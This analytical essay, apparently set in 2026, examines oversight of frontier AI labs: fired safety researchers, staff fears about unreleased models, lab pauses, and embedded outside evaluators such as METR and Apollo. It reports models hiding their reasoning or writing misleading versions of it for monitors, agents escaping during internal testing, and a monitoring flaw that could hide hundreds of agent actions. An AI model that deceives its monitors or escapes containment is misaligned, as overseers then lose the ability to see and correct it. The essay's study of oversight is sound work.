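The researchers' main complaint was about how the dismissals affected the people who remained. They wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not dare to tell auditors what was going on.

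This is second-hand evidence from people who have a grievance, and OpenAI says that fierce internal debate continues. Fear is also hard to measure, because frightened people don't usually tell a reporter that they are afraid. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend on which account of the dismissals is true, because they react to what they believe happened, and OpenAI has told them little about it.

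Overseers could lose a lot of information even if each person becomes only a little more cautious. When staff in the invented company became slightly less willing to report mislabelled decisions, the overseers stopped hearing most of what they used to hear.

Vague rules add to the problem. If a company forbids ten of a hundred possible conversations with outsiders but employees don't know which ten, a sensible employee may also avoid forty of the ninety that are allowed. In their letter, the researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort, and a company that had dismissed people purely to protect its secrets would have good reason to do it.

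The dispute also reached Congress, where twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They could embarrass the company, but they couldn't order it to do either.

### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

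*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources who knew about debates inside the companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

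These sources report that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, premise 1 is weaker than a shortage of overseers alone would make it, because an oversight body that reads a sample of a model's notes learns little if the model tailors them to its readers.

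The report can't show how common the worry is, because two dozen people are a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees, and a reporter looking for worried staff will find them. Several employees at AI companies said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, but executives may have seen the same evidence and judged it differently. Both companies replied in fairly general terms. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

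The companies' employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A review held only before public release would then come too late, as Stix and colleagues had warned. Models can escape while a company is still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Why caution is hard to organise

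In a 2023 online essay, a manager with long experience of trying to change how organisations work argued that caution would be difficult even with good leaders, so these conflicts may not be due mainly to greedy or stubborn ones. He was considering a common plan for developing AI safely, in which a company builds a slightly more capable system, uses it to help with safety research, and checks before every step whether the next system will be safe to run. The plan works only if the company is prepared to stop at any step for as long as it takes.

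Halting a dangerous project is unpleasant for practical reasons. The manager has staff waiting for instructions just when she needs time to think. They become demoralised if she tells them to do nothing, but may carry on with the dangerous work unsupervised if she tells them to find something useful to do. They may also worry about losing their jobs and press her to restart the project. Those who disagree with the pause can take what they know to a competitor, roughly as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023.

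The essay also argued that an organisation can have very few real priorities. Many people at AI companies seemed to place this kind of readiness among their top seven, but the essay argued that it would not happen unless it was in the top three. It compared AI developers with a group of hospitals that set out to reduce serious accidents and reported large improvements after about eight years, though it expressed uncertainty about whether to believe the figures. Hospitals had an easier task, since doctors can see when they have harmed a patient.

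OpenAI's pauses in 2026 partly test this argument. The August pause lasted two weeks, which people can easily fill with tidying up and planning. The September pause had no end date and was apparently still in force five weeks later, when the House Democrats asked Altman not to lift it. So a large developer can stop important work for longer than a sceptic might have expected. But OpenAI paused under intense public scrutiny, while many people in the industry, including its rivals' leaders, were calling for a slower pace. A company that paused alone, for a danger only its own overseers could see, would find it much harder to keep its best researchers.

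One reader of the essay objected that companies seldom develop such habits by themselves. He thought almost all companies with mature risk management have it because a regulator can fine or embarrass them. This is probably too strong, but it fits banks and nuclear plants well. It would also explain why AI developers, which have faced few binding rules, depend so much on what their leaders happen to want.

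### What ten concerned people could do

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a gloomier case, in which a company is in a hurry and its leaders pay lip service to the dangers of AI. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that it could lose control of its systems. With about a thousand researchers at the company, they would be one in a hundred, the same proportion as the overseers in the full design, but they would have no stop authority and no power over appointments.

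Shlegeris thought that ten employees working on safety could only make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures would have to use few resources, and they would have to do any complicated work themselves, because the company would drop a measure as soon as it slowed other people down. They could still build monitoring tools, collect evidence of danger and use research done elsewhere. He concluded that having ten such people was much better than having none.

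A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work, since even asking for information takes up a colleague's time. He later accepted that checking records of how the company had used its own models was an exception. Such checks take up no colleagues' time until they find something. If they flag twenty cases a week and each takes an engineer an hour to explain, the company loses half of one engineer's time, which a manager might accept even if impatient. But checking records afterwards does not help against a disaster that unfolds within an hour.

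The commenter also doubted that the ten would get the 3 per cent of the company's computing power that Shlegeris sometimes imagined for them, and thought 0.3 per cent more likely. Another commenter pointed out that 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team, and doubted that a company in a hurry would spend that much on a subject it did not care about.

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had wanted the company and its competitors to give up a type of design that might have made their models more capable, a much bigger sacrifice than adopting a monitoring tool. If they are right about why they lost their jobs, their dismissal is what Shlegeris would have predicted for people with little political capital who interfere with everyone else's work. If OpenAI is right, they could have made the same request and kept their jobs by handling information differently.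 Shlegeris had developed many of his ideas in conversation with Greenblatt, the researcher whom OpenAI later suspected of the leak, so contact with helpful outsiders can also use up political capital.

A company can also get rid of its ten concerned people without dismissing any of them. One commenter feared that managers would come to see people who worry about losing control of AI as a source of trouble and avoid hiring them. If the ten stay three years on average, the company has to hire about three replacements a year. If it stopped hiring them, most of the ten would be gone within a few years, with no dismissals for anyone to protest against.

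## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

Managers have less power over outsiders than over employees who worry about safety. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting other organisations place staff inside them, hoping to combine an employee's access with an outsider's independence. These embedded evaluators assess the company, but another organisation decides their pay and promotion.

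Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to the idea in an essay on 12 September. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei thought evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks accurately, and within days it had apparently become more flexible.

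### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, CNA reported. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may tell the METR employees anything they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits.

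The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers were worried about architectures that let a model reason for longer while writing down less. METR might notice such a change from a model's behaviour, but Anthropic would not have to explain it.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This lets readers at least learn that something important is missing.

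METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The lowest tier does not meet the last of the four conditions Anthropic named for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

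Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Faculty's work will include testing models and their safeguards, but in October Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

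### What METR has reported so far

As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report from the October placement. But METR had published findings from earlier projects at both companies, which give some idea of what embedded evaluators can achieve.

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI, testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to disclose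 independently what OpenAI redacted from the summary, so an outsider cannot tell how much is missing.

From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how quickly the company's models were improving. It concluded on 5 November that they were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

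METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This shows what inside access can add, because an outsider with only the public report could hardly have made the comparison. The understatement may also matter under Anthropic's own rules. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety framework.

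But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the danger worse.

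His second argument is serious, since a public explanation of the speed-up could well help a less careful rival. But it does not justify hiding the evidence from everybody. Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a few people who have no stake in its sales, such as the trustees who appoint most of its board, and those people could say publicly whether they agreed with METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

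On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, which it calls assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord. The table summarises the terms, mostly as thezvi quotes or describes them.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
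| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
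| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. Its team of six will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that the models do not try to do so in demanding tests, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which the researchers in the summer pilot could not do.

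METR will set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on what the assessment should cover. Goodfire will work more like a contractor, looking for problems in training runs and helping OpenAI's researchers fix them. This may make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about the company.

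### The dispute over employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work.

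Access to Slack matters because people write more freely to a colleague than in a document meant for an auditor. Staff might write in a safety report that a model passed a test, while their messages from that week show that it failed twice and that somebody then changed the test. An assessor who sees only the report would not know to ask about the failures or the change.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said it was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These replies are a reasonable defence of a pilot, and METR's access at Anthropic also followed many smaller reviews. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the terms. OpenAI already knows what access an employee has, and could have started from that and listed the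 exceptions, as Anthropic did.

The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed saw the announcement as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to negotiate at all. He said nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms support his main point.

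None of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi pointed out. Internal audit could do this.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell, a security consultant, told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. If the invented company had six evaluators, there would be one for every 833 staff. If each evaluator worked 1,800 hours a year and each check took nine hours, the six could examine 1,200 of the company's 200,000 decisions, or 0.6 per cent.

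That is far too few for a patrol. But METR's staff can do more good by testing what the company claims about its risks. If a risk report rested on twenty important claims, the six staff could spend 540 hours a year on each, or more than three months of one person's work. They would still miss a danger the report left out, unless somebody told them about it.

Too little time can also make evaluators depend on the technology they are examining. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. At eight hours a day, they had 144 hours between them, enough to spend one minute on each of about 8,600 of the more than 70,000 messages and files. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse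 than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Krell thought the number of embedded evaluators should grow as models become more capable. It would also be sensible to add evaluators as the number of training runs grows, because if a company doubles its runs, the same six people have half as much time for each.

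### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations, though developers give it free access to their models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* notes that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

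An outside evaluator still needs developers' permission to enter. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models loses much of its purpose without access to them, so access can work as a reward, much as a fee does. METR (2026) nevertheless criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic gave it more access five months later. This is encouraging, but it shows only how Anthropic reacted to criticism of one report, and such criticism is easier to tolerate than advice to cancel a product.

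An evaluator with several clients can risk offending one of them. The companies have discussed forbidding evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would leave each evaluator dependent on a single company. A ban that applied only to individuals would do less damage, because METR could still send different people to each developer.

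Accenture's position is more difficult. Anthropic pays it directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two also do other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers said in a published letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. It might report honestly anyway, but an unfavourable report could put its much larger business with Anthropic at risk.

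Anthropic's tiers may also influence evaluators who have no commercial ties to it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company that decides whether it moves up a tier.

### Whether staff will talk to them

Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. An engineer might still hesitate to mention a problem if METR could publish it a month later. METR can reduce this worry by interviewing people in private and using what they say only to decide where to look. The day before Anthropic announced the access, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has guaranteed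 them.

OpenAI gives its staff more reason to be careful. It chooses whom Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report something in confidence therefore has to let the company know that they are talking to Apollo. The recent dismissals of three people who had worked with outside safety organisations have probably made this harder.

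Suppose 500 people work on a model and ten of them know about a serious problem. If OpenAI picked 25 of the 500 at random for the assessors to interview, the chance of including at least one of the ten would be about 40 per cent. If managers picked the people they expected to be reassuring, the chance would be lower. Assessors can ask to speak to others, but they have to know whom to ask for.

Even when employees speak frankly, Apollo cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable, because a remark over lunch may be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

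### Evaluators who can only report

Neither company has given its evaluators stop authority or any say over appointments. They can report their findings to managers and, within the agreed limits, to the public. The advantage is that evaluators never have to defend an approval of their own, and managers remain fully responsible, as Anthropic stressed when it announced its partnership with Accenture.

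The evaluators' influence depends on how much the company fears publicity. Suppose they find 60 per cent of serious dangers, and leaders act on 30 per cent of private warnings and 50 per cent of public ones. The company then stops 18 per cent of serious dangers if the evaluators can publish nothing, and 30 per cent if they can publish everything. If redactions keep half of the warnings private, it stops 24 per cent.

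METR's November reports came two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had more reason than usual to care about its reputation. McCandlish responded by promising a report on how fast Anthropic was progressing, where it stood against its safety framework, and new safety measures. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but METR could not have made him slow anything down if he had disagreed.

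Outside evaluators also have no power over staff careers. Impressing METR won't help a team leader at Anthropic get promoted unless her managers care what METR thinks. They could make METR's opinion part of her appraisal, for example by asking whether she had answered its questions fully. But METR would then be judging people as well as models, and staff might become more guarded around it.

### The comparison with bank examiners

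Anthropic compared its arrangement with the use of resident examiners in large banks. The daily work is similar in that people employed by another organisation work on site, read internal documents and look for risks before they harm the public.

Bank examiners have legal authority that METR lacks at Anthropic. A bank cannot choose its examiners, keep them out or dismiss them because it dislikes their findings. American bank regulators can demand records, impose fines, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove its officers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if Anthropic withdrew it, METR could do little except tell people. Large banks must also pay fees towards their own supervision, so regulators do not have to please a bank to get its money.

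Krell added that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process, so he thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. METR can publish what it finds, which bank examiners usually cannot do. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, so the public may learn of a problem only when the bank is already in trouble.

Supervisors with legal powers may not use them. Critics of the New York Fed found that its supervisors seemed to defer to the banks. But an examiner with determined superiors can get a dangerous practice stopped against the bank's wishes. Evaluators embedded in AI developers cannot do this, however determined they are. A law could give them a right of entry and let a regulator act on their findings. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand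 over documents, though usually long after the event.

### A standards body run by the developers

OpenAI could no longer point to the lack of standards if the industry agreed on some. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body to agree on standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

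Three competitors have some reason to write strict rules, since each would like the other two to face thorough evaluators. But each would have to accept the same evaluators, and all three want to protect their designs and launch dates, so they could easily agree on rules that none of them finds inconvenient. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

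The body could still collect fees from all its members and assign evaluators to them at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, which is difficult for one company to do alone. An evaluator who offended Google would then still get her next assignment. The body could also set minimum terms, such as access to internal messages and private interviews with any employee who agrees. However, a member that disliked the results could leave, and without legal backing the body could do little more than announce the departure.
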